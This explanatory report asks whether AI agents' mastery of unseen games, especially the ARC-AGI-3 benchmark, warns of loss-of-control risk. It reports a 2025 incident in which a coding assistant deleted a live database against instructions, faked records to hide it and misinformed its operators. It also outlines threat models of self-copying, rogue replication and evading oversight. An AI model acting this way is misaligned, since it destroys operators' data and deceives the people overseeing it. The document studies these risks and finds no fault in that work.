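# What performance on never-before-seen games reveals about long-horizon agentic risk

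## The question and its terms

An AI agent is a program, today usually running on a large language model, that takes actions in pursuit of a goal. Researchers have long tested agents on games, because games have built-in scores and playing badly harms nobody. In many of these tests, the agent could practise the game beforehand. Other tests measure how well the agent learns an unseen game, meaning one whose rules, levels or goals it did not encounter in training. The question in this report is whether people should worry more about losing control of an agent if it masters unseen games.

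Success at unfamiliar games could indicate risk, because a system that can work out a new environment without instructions, and then act in it over many steps, has part of what it would need to operate without people. The European Union's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI* (2025), which developers of the most capable models can sign, lists learning new tasks, long-horizon planning and autonomous operation among the possible sources of large-scale risk. But the same list includes eleven other capabilities, and a puzzle made of coloured tiles is very different from a company's servers. How much the games reveal depends on what they require of an agent and what people fear an agent might do.

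### The loop, and a very small game

A game-playing agent repeatedly receives an observation, such as a picture or a line of text, and chooses an action. The environment then changes and returns a new observation, sometimes with feedback such as points. The usual mathematical description is a Markov decision process, which consists of a set of states S, a set of actions A, a transition rule T(s′ | s, a) that gives the probability of reaching state s′ from state s by action a, and a reward R(s, a). In most games worth testing, the agent cannot observe part of the state, called hidden state, so the description also needs a rule for what the agent observes in each state. An agent that knew the full description could in principle compute the best way to play, but in an unseen game it has to learn the description by playing.

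In an invented example, five squares lie in a row, numbered 1 to 5, and the agent starts on square 3. Square 1 is blue and square 5 is a door. The agent can only move left or right, and an attempt ends after eight moves. The designer tells the agent to get through the door and explains nothing else. The door stays locked until the agent has stepped on the blue square, but the agent doesn't know this rule. Nothing on the screen changes when the door unlocks, so the only hidden state is whether the door is locked. Getting through the door earns a reward of 1, everything else earns 0, and the door locks again at the start of each attempt.

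On its first attempt, the agent moves right twice and bumps into a shut door. Pushing again would teach it nothing, so it walks four squares left to see what the blue square does, but nothing visible happens. The agent has now used six moves and is four squares from the door, and the attempt fails. The moves earned no reward, but the agent learned that the door does not open on a first visit and that it can reach the blue square. Acting to learn how an environment works, as the agent did here, is called exploration.

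On the second attempt, the agent suspects that the blue square matters. Checking the door again before going to the blue square and back would take 2 + 4 + 4 = 10 moves, two more than the limit. Going to the blue square first and then to the door takes 2 + 4 = 6. Choosing a sequence of actions by predicting where it leads is called planning. The agent goes left twice and right four times, and the door opens.

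The agent earned the reward on its sixth move by stepping right onto the door. The same step had failed on the first attempt, so something earlier made the difference. It might have been the blue square, crossing square 2 on the way there, or the passing of time, if the door opens by itself after five moves. Credit assignment means working out which earlier actions caused a later success or failure. The agent can find out which it was with two more attempts. In one, it moves back and forth between squares 3 and 4 and steps onto the door on move six, which tests the timer. In the other, it visits square 2 but not square 1 before trying the door. An agent that skips these tests and credits the whole string of six moves will keep winning this level, but will fail as soon as the designer swaps the blue square and the door.

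The three demands are tangled together in play, but a designer can turn each one down separately. Print the rule on the screen and there is nothing left to explore. Remove the move limit and the agent hardly needs to plan. Let the door swing open in plain sight when the agent touches blue, and credit assignment becomes trivial. Two games on which an agent gets the same score may therefore test quite different skills. The *Behaviour Suite for Reinforcement Learning* (2019) takes this separation seriously: it is a collection of small experiments, each of which targets a particular issue such as exploration or memory. (Reinforcement learning is the training of agents by reward.)

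### Four ways for a game to be new

"Never seen before" is a broad term. *NovGrid* (2022), a simple grid world for testing how agents respond to change, treats novelty as a transformation from one decision process, M, to another, M′. Anything in M may change except how the agent makes decisions.

The mildest change is a new level of a known game. The row grows to seven squares and the blue one moves, but blue still unlocks the door. Designers can make many such levels by procedural generation, which uses an algorithm to create levels or rules so that each test can have new ones. In *Learn2Play Bench* (2026), a set of text games with hidden rules, ten games repeat the same situation in every episode. Ten others keep the core rule but reshuffle what the agent sees, so memorising a list of moves doesn't help.

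A new game of a known type requires more. For example, if a lever lowers a drawbridge off-screen, a player who has met hidden switches in other games has a head start, even though nothing looks the same. *Assessing Adaptive World Models in Machines with Novel Games* (2025) recommends including sets of games designed so that an abstract principle from one game carries over to another with very different surface rules.

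New rules can also appear in a familiar game, as when the blue square now locks the door. *Detecting and Adapting to Novelty in Games* (2021) compares this to the "house rules" people meet when they play a board game at a friend's home. *Learn2Play Bench* adds rules that contradict common sense. In one of its games, stealing a colleague's lunch helps the player get promoted. *NovGrid* sorts rule changes by their effect on the best solution, which partly determines how much they hurt performance. A door that used to need one key may now need two, a different one, or none. The last case is awkward to test because an agent that keeps fetching the key still gets through and may never discover the change.

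Finally, the designer may leave the goal unstated, which in the five-square game would mean not mentioning the door. The agent would then have to infer what counts as winning, possibly with no feedback until it had won, and it could not plan until it had at least a guess at the goal. ARC-AGI-3, a test from the organisation ARC Prize, leaves the goal unstated.

The boundaries between these kinds are not sharp. *Generating Novelty in Open-World Multi-Agent Strategic Board Games* (2025), which uses Monopoly, notes that rule changes can be so large that they in effect create a different domain. *A Framework for Characterizing Novel Environment Transformations in General Environments* (2023) sets out a finer scheme of eight levels, from single objects and agents, through relations and events, to whole environments. All these schemes compare one game with another, so they can't settle whether a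 game is new to a particular model, which depends on the model's training data.

### Long tasks, and what a score belongs to

A long-horizon task takes many dependent steps, and early choices affect results much later. The dependence matters more than the number of steps. Sorting a thousand unrelated emails is a thousand short tasks, but moving a company's records to a new system is one long task, because a wrong decision about formats on the first day may not surface until the third week. Long tasks are hard because the chance of failure accumulates over the steps. If every one of 100 steps must succeed and each does so independently with probability 0.99, the whole task succeeds with probability 0.99^100, or about 37%. At 0.999 per step, it is about 90%. This is only a rough picture, since real agents can notice and repair mistakes, but it explains why a small gain in reliability can make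 much longer tasks feasible. A common measure of this ability is the time horizon, which is the length of task an agent completes at a given success rate, usually 50%. Length here means how long the task takes skilled people.

A language model needs a harness to play a game. The harness is the software that gives the model observations and tools, keeps its memory and carries out its actions. It can determine the outcome. In the five-square game, the model can compare its two visits to the door if the harness keeps a log of the first attempt, but not if the harness wipes everything between attempts, however well the model reasons. Building a better harness is one form of elicitation, the work testers do to bring out a model's best performance. The *Code of Practice* treats elicitation as a condition of accurate measurement, since a model may score low only because testers put too little effort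 into it.

Even a well-elicited score measures capability, which is what a system can do, rather than propensity, which is what it tends to do. According to *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Koivula et al., 2026), certain capabilities could allow a system to become uncontrollable, and its propensities indicate whether it would use them to that end. For example, an agent might be able to copy itself to another server but never do it. The paper also concedes that capabilities and propensities are sometimes hard to distinguish. *The Loss of Control Playbook* (Stix, Hallensleben et al., 2025) sets both aside as too poorly understood to build on and concentrates on opportunity, meaning where people deploy a system, what it can reach from there and what they permit it to do.

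### Loss of control

Loss of control is, roughly, a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, correct or stop an AI system. The *Code of Practice* uses nearly the same wording, but there is no agreement on a more precise definition. A policy practitioner interviewed for *Signals in the Noise* (2026), a study of how public information might help detect such events, said the term remains "poorly defined to date". Stix and colleagues compared a range of definitions and found that they differ on how intelligent the system has to be, whether the loss concerns control or only oversight, and whether people could ever regain what they had lost.

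A real incident shows how much definitions of loss of control differ. Tkeshelashvili, Verma and Kelly (2026), in *AI Loss of Control Risk*, describe a coding assistant that deleted a company's live database in 2025, during a freeze on all changes and against repeated instructions. It then created more than 4,000 fake user records, which masked the deletion, and wrongly told its operators that they could not restore the data. A bill that Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced in the US Senate in 2025 counts any scenario in which a system behaves contrary to its instructions, so on a literal reading this was loss of control. Stix and colleagues would probably call it a "deviation", their mildest degree, for harm that people can contain fairly easily. Their next degree is "bounded" loss of control, which is very damaging and hard to contain, followed by "strict" loss of control,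 which is permanent and as severe as human extinction. Carlucci, Fillingham and colleagues (2026), in *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk*, define the term for AI systems used inside the company that develops them. Under their definition, the classification depends on whether people can still constrain, audit, reverse or halt the system's changes in time to prevent serious harm.

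Loss of control can also be passive or active, a distinction Tkeshelashvili and colleagues credit to the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. In passive loss of control, people hand decisions over to a system, because competitors are doing so or because the system seems trustworthy, until the decisions become too complex or opaque for anyone to oversee. This shift can be gradual. In active loss of control, the system itself evades or resists oversight, for instance by hiding what it has done or avoiding shutdown. The worry about unseen games mostly concerns the active kind, since a system that resists people has to cope with situations nobody prepared it for. High scores could also contribute to passive loss of control if they persuade people to delegate more, but assessing that risk would mean observing people's behavior.

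### What a warning has to do

An early-warning indicator is a measurement that changes before a danger arrives, early enough for people to act. How early depends on the response. If a developer needs six months to put new safeguards in place, three months' warning is too little. The indicator must also miss few real cases and raise few false alarms, but lowering its threshold to catch more real cases also produces more false alarms. False alarms are a particular problem when the danger is rare. If two of a hundred models are dangerous, an indicator that flags both, along with one in ten of the harmless models, will raise about twelve alarms, of which about ten will be false. Few developers would keep pausing their work if most alarms were false.

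Stix and colleagues warn that without a workable definition of loss of control, people may raise false alarms over events that fall short of it and miss the early signs of a real one. Tkeshelashvili and colleagues borrow two terms from military intelligence, where an indicator is something to watch for and an indication is evidence that it is happening. An agent's skill at unseen games could at best be an indicator of where to look.

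As Carlucci and colleagues point out, no catastrophic loss-of-control event has occurred so far, so nobody can count how many a given indicator would have caught. Researchers instead have to check the indicator against a stand-in, such as the length of the tasks that agents complete on their own or their misbehaviour in experiments, and then argue that the stand-in resembles the danger.

Such arguments depend on validity, and Uuk and colleagues, who examine the quality of the evidence on loss of control, distinguish three kinds. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures the property its makers say it measures. If an agent beats the five-square game because its training data included a thousand similar games, its win shows recall and is little evidence of an ability to explore. Content validity is the degree to which the test covers all of that property. A game that can be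 won in six moves tests very little of an agent's ability to plan. External validity is the degree to which a finding holds outside the test, for example in a company's network, where an agent that explores by trial and error cannot count on a fresh attempt after a bad move.

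## ARC-AGI-3: how it works and how scores rose in 2026

ARC-AGI-3 is a collection of 135 small puzzle games that come with no instructions and no stated goal. The nonprofit ARC Prize, which runs the test, released it on 25 March 2026. François Chollet, who devised the ARC-AGI series, founded the organisation with Mike Knoop in 2024. The two earlier tests in the series are static puzzles, in which the solver studies a few pairs of coloured grids, works out the rule that turns one grid into the other and applies it to a new grid. By November 2026 the best models scored 98.5% on the first test and 95.8% on the second, according to ARC Prize's *Results*. In ARC-AGI-3, the solver has to play the game to gather the kind of evidence that a static puzzle provides at the start.

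In March the best models scored below 1% on ARC-AGI-3. By December the top score was 81% with ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model chooses to save, and 100% with the provider adapter, which also preserves the model's hidden reasoning and compresses long histories. Scores depend on how efficiently an agent plays as well as how many levels it finishes, so they are easy to misread.

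### What the player sees and does

The board is a grid of 64 by 64 cells, each in one of 16 colours. Each game offers the player some or all of seven actions: five keys, an undo, and a click on any cell. Nothing on the board moves until the player acts, although an action can set off a short animation. The designers chose turn-based over real-time play to test reasoning rather than reflexes, according to the ARC Prize Foundation's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3* (2026).

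The model's instructions begin with "You are playing a game. Your goal is to win." The rest explains how to reply, and the model is also told which actions are available. It has to work out what counts as winning, as a player would if the five-square game came with only coloured squares and two buttons.

The games vary a good deal within this format. One, code-named tu93, is a maze with guards and moving patrols. In another, s5i5, the player clicks controls to extend, retract and rotate coloured mechanisms. The code names are deliberately meaningless. The developers have longer names but don't publish them, since a name could give away the goal.

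To keep acquired knowledge from helping, the designers let the games draw only on what psychologists call core knowledge. This includes knowing that objects persist, collide and can hide one another, that shapes have symmetries and an inside and an outside, that things fall and bounce, and that some things pursue goals. The games contain no letters, numbers, or pictures of keys or flowers, and green doesn't mean "go". The designers also compared the games with one another to avoid near-duplicates.

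Each game has at least six levels, and games in the public set have up to ten. The first level is a tutorial, easy enough that a player pressing buttons at random will sometimes win it. Every game contains several mechanics, and later levels combine the ones the player met earlier. Later levels can also take many more actions. In the game vc33, level 1 takes fewer than five actions and level 6 takes about 50.

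ARC Prize divides the 135 games into three sets. The 25 public games are for demonstration, and anyone can study them or train a model on them. ARC Prize released a program that scores 100% on them by replaying human solutions, to show that a public score proves little. Official scores for commercial models come from 55 semi-private games. To run a model on these, ARC Prize must send the frames to the company's servers. Its testing policy requires companies to agree not to retain the data, but ARC Prize accepts that some could leak over time. The remaining 55 games are fully private, and ARC Prize uses them for its annual competition.

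ARC Prize has contradicted itself about which set of games is harder. Its technical paper describes the private games as significantly more difficult than the public ones for both people and AI, while its testing policy describes the public games as harder than the semi-private ones. Zeng, Wang and colleagues report in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* that OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.33% on the public set and 7.78% on the semi-private set, which fits the technical paper. One model's scores can't settle which set is harder, and until that is known, the gap between a model's scores on the two sets is weak evidence about whether it has trained on the public games.

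### Four abilities, and a guard against luck

ARC Prize claims that the games test four abilities: exploration, modelling, goal-setting, and planning and execution. Modelling means turning observations into an account of the game that predicts what will happen next. Goal-setting means identifying a state worth reaching without being told the goal. Execution includes changing course when the results are unexpected.

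The test doesn't separately measure the four abilities a player is said to need. If one agent fails a level because it pursues the wrong goal despite understanding every rule, and another fails because it never tries half the buttons, both score zero on that level.

A player could also win by luck, without any of the four abilities. ARC Prize learned this from a preview competition in the summer of 2025. The winning entry, StochasticGoose, scored 12.58% with a small neural network that learned to predict which actions would change the picture. The runner-up scored 6.71% by building a map of the states it had seen. Both searched widely in the hope of finding a winning combination. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Preview 30-Day Learnings* concedes that some of the preview games were too susceptible to random search.

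For the full release, they therefore tested the games with automated players that pressed buttons at random. A first run of up to 50,000 moves caught games that were trivially easy. In a second run of a million moves, the random players had to fail every level after the tutorial. A third run, also of a million moves, covered every level and was also used to find bugs.

Another program then treated each level as a graph, with a node for every distinct state and an arrow for every action that leads from one state to another. ARC Prize could calculate how often random play would win from the finished graph, or put bounds on that probability from a partial one. The threshold for accepting a level was at most one random win in 10,000 tries. Random play would win the first level of the game ls20, the paper's example, once in 355 tries, which makes it far too easy by this standard but presumably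 acceptable as a tutorial.

These checks make blind luck an unlikely explanation for progress beyond the first level. They do much less against systematic search, in which a program remembers where it has been and never tries the same thing twice. ARC Prize addresses this by penalizing search in the scoring.

### How the score works

The official measure, relative human action efficiency, compares the number of actions an agent takes to finish a level against a human baseline. Only actions that affect the game count, so the agent can reason for any length of time between moves without lowering its score.

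Let h be the human baseline for a level and a the number of actions the agent took. The paper gives the level score as:

S = min(1.15, h / a)²

A level the agent doesn't finish scores 0. For a game with n levels, of which the agent finished the first k, the game score is the smaller of two numbers:

E = min[ (1 + 2 + … + k) / (1 + 2 + … + n), (1·S₁ + 2·S₂ + … + n·Sₙ) / (1 + 2 + … + n) ]

The first number is a cap that depends on how far the agent got. The second is an average of the level scores, weighted by level number so that late levels count for more than the tutorial. The total score is the unweighted average of E over all the games.

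If the human baseline for a level is 20 actions and the agent takes 40, the ratio is 0.5, and squaring it gives a level score of 25%. If the game has six levels, the weights add up to 21. An agent that finishes the first four levels at this pace and then gets stuck has a game score of (1 + 2 + 3 + 4) × 0.25 / 21, or about 12%. If it had played those four levels at the human pace, it would have scored 10/21, or about 48%, and because of the cap, using even fewer actions would not have raised its score. Finishing all six levels with twice the human number of actions would have earned 25%.

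The cap of 1.15 limits how much an agent can gain from a shortcut, but ARC Prize has described it in two conflicting ways. The paper's equation limits the ratio to 1.15 and then squares it, which allows a level score of up to 1.32. The paper's text and ARC Prize's current documentation, *ARC-AGI-3 Scoring Methodology*, set the maximum level score at 1.15. Under either rule, an agent can score 100% for a game without matching people on every level, but the rules differ in how much slower it can be. If an agent earns the maximum on the first five levels of a six-level game, the documented rule lets it use up to 26% more actions than the baseline on the last level and still score 100%. Under the printed equation, it could use more than twice the baseline.

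ARC Prize also stops a model once it has used five times the median human number of actions on a level, because a full run can cost tens of thousands of dollars. A finished level therefore scores at least about 4%, so a very low total means the model finished few levels. In a six-level game, finishing only the tutorial at the human pace earns 1/21, or 4.8%. A model could total 0.5% by doing this in about one game in ten and finishing nothing else.

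Squaring also distorts how progress looks over time. An agent that finishes every level with five times the baseline number of actions scores 4%. If it halves its actions it scores 16%, and if it halves them again, 64%. Scores would therefore stay low for a long time and then rise sharply, even if efficiency improved steadily. This makes the score less suitable as an early warning, although the problem matters less if models improve mainly by finishing more levels.

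### The people behind the baseline

The baseline was originally the second-best human performance on each level. On 14 April 2026, soon after launch, ARC Prize's *Measuring Human Performance on ARC-AGI-3* replaced this with the upper median among the people who finished the level, which means third place if four or five people did. The organisers had found at least one level where an early choice, made before the player could know better, ruled out the shortest solution. Against a very tight baseline, one such unlucky choice dominated the score. At the same time, ARC Prize raised the cap on each level from 100% to 115%, so that one below-par level would no longer spoil the score for an otherwise excellent game.

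ARC Prize estimated the combined effect at about half a percentage point for both people and AI, but the leading models scored below 1% at the time. The effect on a single level can be large. If the second-best person took 16 actions and the median person took 20, an agent that takes 20 now scores 100% instead of 64%. Today's high scores measure agents against a typical successful player, and they would probably be lower under the launch rule.

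The human data come from members of the public whom ARC Prize tested in San Francisco. According to the technical paper, 486 participants made 2,893 attempts at 414 candidate games. (The April post gives 458 participants, and ARC Prize has since rounded the number to 500.) ARC Prize did not choose them for skill at puzzles or tell them that the games were a test for AI. It paid each participant $115 to $140 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for every game they finished. Participants tried about nine games each and had one attempt at each game, though they could restart a level. Staff prompted them to wrap up an attempt after 20 minutes and stopped them at 30. A typical winning attempt took about eight minutes.

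A game qualified only if at least two people, out of about ten who tried it, finished every level. This rule is the basis for the line "Humans score 100%" in ARC Prize's *Announcing ARC-AGI-3* (2026). The line means that some people can finish each game, not that a typical person can finish them all. In the data for the 25 public games, 145 of 342 attempts (42%) ended in a complete win. All ten people who tried r11l finished it. Only two of 14 finished bp35, although four others got through eight of its nine levels.

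Because the baseline leaves out everyone who got stuck, on the hardest levels it is based on very few people. Only two of the 12 people who tried sp80 finished its last level, so ARC Prize's rule sets the baseline there at the slower person's result. The organisers also excluded sessions in which people rushed through the games with little effort. An agent that scores 100% has therefore done considerably better than the average participant, most obviously because it never got stuck.

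### From under 1% to 81%

At launch, the leading models could barely get past a tutorial. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 scored highest. Published figures for the top score in March range from 0.26% to 0.51%, and the change of baseline probably explains most of the spread. The lowest figure is from the launch post, which used the original scoring. The technical paper, dated six days after the change, lists Opus 4.6 at 0.50%, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview at 0.40%, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 at 0.20% and xAI's Grok-4.20 at 0.10%. Zeng and colleagues give 0.51% for the launch, presumably the same result rounded differently.

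Scores changed little in the spring. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7 both stayed below 1%, according to The Decoder's *Even the latest AI models make three systematic reasoning errors*, which cites ARC Prize's analysis of 160 of the models' games. GPT-5.6 Sol then reached 7.78% on 9 July, and Claude Opus 5 reached 30.16% on 24 July.

Opus 5 might have done even better, since ARC Prize had time to test it only at the second-highest level of reasoning effort. According to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026), it finished five public games that no model had beaten before. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* noted that it played four of these at or above the human level. ARC Prize credited the jump to stronger logical reasoning.

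In early September, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with the standard harness (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*). ARC Prize also began reporting results with the provider adapter, with which the same model scored 99.9%. Some news coverage compared that 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the standard harness. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* later corrected the comparison. With the standard harness, the score rose from 7.8% to 62.7% in about eight weeks.

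ARC Prize released its 2026 results on 4 December. *ARC Prize 2026* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Claude Fable 5.2 led under the standard harness with 81.2%, ahead of GPT-6.2 Astra with 70.3%. With the provider adapter, GPT-6.2 Astra became the first model to score 100%.

| Date | Model | Standard harness | Provider adapter |
|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | – |
| 9 July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | – |
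| 24 July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | – |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.9% |
| Reported in December | Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |
| Reported in December | GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| Reported in December | Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |

Small differences in this table deserve little weight, because ARC Prize publishes only one run per setting and each of the 55 games is worth 1.8 points. Larger differences also call for caution. In the September results, GPT-6 Astra scored 35.2% under the standard harness with reasoning switched off but only 17.5% at low effort, a gap of nearly ten games. Either a little reasoning lowers scores in this harness or single runs vary a lot. Neither would cast doubt on the overall trend, which covers 80 points and models from several companies.

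But the rise was far from universal. Inkling 2 Small, which Thinking Machines released in November, scored 96.5% and 81.7% on the two static tests and 2.55% on ARC-AGI-3. The October version of DeepSeek V4.1 Flash scored 94.5%, 78.1% and 5.81% on the same three tests. Models that are good at inferring a rule from examples can still be poor at playing a game whose rules they have to discover. The best models' gains in 2026 therefore didn't come simply from improving at the skill the older puzzles measure.

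Teams outside the largest companies have also achieved high scores. In ARC Prize's 2026 competition, entries had to run offline on modest hardware, but their makers could design the whole system around the test. Faisal reported that the winner, Tufa Labs, scored 72.56%. *No Silver Bullets for Top-Ranked ARC-AGI-2 & 3 Agents* (Frieder, 2026) describes another entry, which scored 75.56% on the competition's public leaderboard with one graphics card in nine hours. The agent used an openly available model, Qwen3.8-Flash-Next. It tried short bursts of actions to test its guesses about the rules, and kept files of confirmed rules, rejected guesses and reusable scripts. These scores don't belong in the table because the systems were purpose-built. A closer comparison is the 2025 preview winner, which was also purpose-built and scored 12.58% on games that were easier to win by searching.

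### Fewer moves than people

ARC Prize had expected the number of moves to distinguish people from AI for longer than it did. After the 2025 preview, it described a clear gap between the two on this measure. Before the launch, it predicted that AI systems might need far more exploration than people even in the games they solved.

GPT-6 Astra, by contrast, used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96.0% of levels, and 51.7% fewer per level on average, when run with the provider adapter at maximum effort. ARC Prize now sees a nearly all-or-nothing pattern, in which systems that rely on brute force still waste moves, but a leading model that has understood how a game works generally uses about as few actions as people do. If that holds for other models, most of the rise in 2026 came from models understanding more of the games, and the squaring in the formula had less effect on the curve.

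Astra recorded the rules and state of each game in its own compact shorthand. In one line of its notes on s5i5, it planned to extend the colour 8 mechanism to length 3, retract the colour 10 mechanism to length 2, then shorten the colour 8 mechanism to length 1. Other notes paired each operation with the coordinates of the button that performed it. An agent with notes like these can work out a sequence before acting, which saves moves.

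The comparison with people is uneven in some ways. Astra had no limit on how long it could think between actions, while the participants had about 20 minutes per game. The adapter preserved Astra's earlier reasoning, but the participants had no scratch pad. They also earned $5 for finishing, regardless of how many moves they took, so it often made sense for them to press a button just to see what happened. Astra's run cost $17,332, or about $315 per game, compared with roughly $13 for each game a participant attempted.

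The result still matters. An AI agent learning a new system by trial and error, like a person, makes mistakes that others can see. An agent that needs only a few trials would give the people overseeing it fewer visible mistakes and less time to react to them. But ARC-AGI-3 is a forgiving setting for this kind of learning. Its games are deterministic, so the same action in the same state always has the same result, and each has a fixed goal that the player can reach. ARC Prize cautioned that the test doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it did not claim that Astra had reached general intelligence.

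### ARC-AGI-4

The organisers connect the games to harder work. According to Faisal, they think two mathematical results of 2026 drew on the same abilities as ARC-AGI-3, namely acquiring goals, planning, memory and exploration. The results were OpenAI's proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations and the proof of the Riemann hypothesis that Levent Alpöge produced with Claude. This is an interpretation, as the same models improved not only at games and mathematics that year but also at many other things.

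ARC Prize plans to launch ARC-AGI-4 in the first quarter of 2027. In September it was still considering how to test open-ended innovation and recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. By December it had settled on the "invention gap", its term for tasks that can't be solved without new ideas. It aims to publish a new version of the test roughly every year, partly because the semi-private games become less secret with each model tested on them. ARC-AGI-3 can still be used to rank the leading models under the standard harness, where the best is 19 points short of the maximum, but with the provider adapter it can no longer measure improvement at the top.

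## Three views on what the scores say about risk

In 2026 the best score on ARC-AGI-3 with the standard harness rose from below 1% to 81%. Whether that rise is a warning about loss of control depends on where the danger comes from. It is a warning if a system needs a general ability to cope with unfamiliar situations before it can act outside human control, and if unseen games measure that ability. If the danger comes from competence at real work, such as programming and research, tests of that work are a better guide than games. If the danger depends on what systems tend to do and what people permit them to do, no capability score is a sufficient warning by itself.

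For short, these are the generality view, the real-work view and the propensity-and-access view. Their supporters have mostly written about AI progress or AI risk in general, so how they would interpret a game score has to be partly inferred.

### The generality view

Suppose an AI system copied itself to a server that its developer did not control. It would have to find out what it could do there, keep itself running and react when people tried to remove it. Its training would probably not have covered many of these situations. The argument for treating game scores as a warning starts from cases like this:

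1. A system acting outside human control would meet problems that its training did not cover.
2. To deal with them, it would have to explore, work out how things function, choose its own intermediate goals and change its plans, all without instructions.
3. Unseen games demand the same general ability, and they leave little room for prepared answers.
4. A system that fails at them therefore lacks something it would need, and a system that masters them has it.

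The conclusion is that a rising score is a warning and a low score is reassuring. Even if every premise is true, a low score is stronger evidence of safety than a rising score is of danger, because a system without a necessary ability can't stay out of control for long, while a system that has it may still lack others, such as the ability to break into computers.

ARC Prize's technical paper, *ARC-AGI-3*, supports the middle of this argument. It equates general intelligence with the ability to handle problems that a system wasn't designed or trained to solve, and it calls goal-setting a "cornerstone of autonomy". It also says that the reasoning models of early 2026 could automate work only in fields where they already had enough knowledge and where their answers could be checked exactly. Programming qualifies because a program either passes its tests or doesn't. Extending the models to another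 field meant paying people to collect data and build new checks.

That limit would reassure anyone worried about loss of control, because a system that needs people to prepare it for each new field should struggle in situations nobody has prepared it for. But if a model can learn an unfamiliar game in fewer moves than a person, the limit may be weakening. Ordinary benchmarks could easily miss this change. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, they fail to capture the risks that arise when people use AI in new domains and for novel tasks.

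### ARC Prize's record, and the step it does not take

Supporters of the generality view can also cite ARC Prize's claim, made at the launch of ARC-AGI-3, that its earlier tests had "predicted and tracked major AI breakthroughs, from reasoning models to coding agents".

The claim rests mainly on ARC-AGI-1, the first set of static puzzles, which dates from 2019. Over the next five years, developers improved language models on most benchmarks by training them on more data with more computing power, but the models still did badly on these puzzles. OpenAI then developed o1 and o3, which reason at length before they answer. In December 2024, ARC Prize's *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* reported that a preview of o3 had scored 75.7% within a $10,000 limit on computing costs, and 87.5% with 172 times as much computing power. ARC Prize said o3 could adapt to novel tasks, an ability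 earlier GPT models had never shown. Its 2026 paper says that ARC-AGI-1 was the only benchmark at the time to identify precisely when this kind of reasoning arrived.

This is ARC Prize's assessment of its own test. OpenAI had trained the tested version of o3 on the test's public training puzzles, and it released a different version in April 2025. Still, scores barely moved for five years and then jumped when a new kind of model appeared, so the test was clearly sensitive to something that other benchmarks had obscured.

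But the puzzles detected reasoning models only when someone ran one on the test, after the change had already happened, so "predicted" is too strong a word. The claim of prediction is stronger for coding agents, which became widely useful during 2025 and which *ARC-AGI-3* attributes to the same advance in reasoning. Detecting an ability when it arrives can still provide early warning if the danger takes longer to develop than the ability does.

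ARC Prize's mission statement describes its tests as "a clear and objective measure of progress towards AGI" (artificial general intelligence). Elsewhere, ARC Prize calls ARC-AGI-3 a proxy for general, human-like intelligence. It does not present its scores as a warning about loss of control. It comes closest to a claim about safety in its testing policy, which describes its data as guiding industry decisions about "research, safety, and policy". The 2025 preview page for *ARC-AGI-3* listed "alignment" among the capabilities that interactive tests cover, but didn't explain how a puzzle game would measure it. Alignment is not among the four abilities in the 2026 paper.

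The step from general ability to loss of control is therefore an inference that other people make. Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute, which works mainly on AI safety, makes a version of it in an interview that TWiT's *Beyond Tool AI* summarises. He contrasts today's AI tools, which wait for instructions, with systems that would combine intelligence, generality and autonomy, and he warns against that combination. Uuk and colleagues similarly include generality in what they call agency, one of eight properties they think contribute to loss of control.

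Both discuss AI systems in general. Applying their claims to ARC-AGI-3 also requires showing that the games measure the kind of generality Aguirre and Uuk have in mind. ARC Prize makes an argument for that, but for a different purpose, so the full case for the generality view has to combine claims from people who were answering different questions.

### The real-work view

METR, a research organisation that assesses the capabilities and risks of advanced AI, is the main example of the real-work view. It is best known for measuring agents' time horizons, mostly on software tasks. The case for this kind of evidence is simpler than the case for games:

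1. To escape control or cause great damage, an AI system would have to do particular kinds of work, such as writing software, running servers or carrying out AI research.
2. Skill at one kind of task is uncertain evidence of skill at another, and the less alike they are, the greater the uncertainty.
3. Researchers can test agents on realistic versions of this work and can also study agents that are already doing it inside companies.

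The conclusion is that realistic tasks are the better gauge, and that a game score adds little where good evidence about real work exists.

The kinds of work in the first premise come from specific scenarios. In one, which METR calls rogue replication, a model acquires and defends enough resources to operate independently. In another, AI systems take over AI research, and their abilities might then grow faster than people could adapt the safeguards. Both scenarios would draw heavily on software skills, but neither obviously requires working out the purpose of a coloured grid, as the games do.

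METR also uses evidence from beyond its own tests. Its *November 2025 progress report* (2025) sets out a plan for regular assessments of loss-of-control risk across the industry. These would draw on real-world impacts, capability tests, extrapolation and information requested from the companies. The first attempt, *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), assessed the risk from agents that Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI were using internally. The *June 2026 progress report* (2026) adds a survey, observational evidence and economic modelling of how far AI was automating research and software engineering. According to its website, METR has since assessed how much AI was accelerating research at Anthropic in October 2026.

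A company's records of how much of its research is done by agents directly measure the activity people are worried about. With game scores, someone has to argue that playing the game resembles that activity. The drawback of the records is that they show a change only after it has happened.

The second premise also has a difficulty. In an informal review of the literature, miclchen's *Best Practices for Mitigating AI Loss-of-Control Risk* points out that agents do better on well-specified tasks with clear tests than on messy ones. The tasks that matter most for loss of control, such as sabotage or setting up an unauthorised copy, are messy because they have no test suite or list of requirements. A supporter of the generality view could reply that a game with no instructions resembles sabotage in this respect more than a tidy programming task does, even though the programming task involves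 real code. So a "realistic" task could be one with the same subject matter as the dangerous work or one that leaves the agent equally uncertain about what to do.

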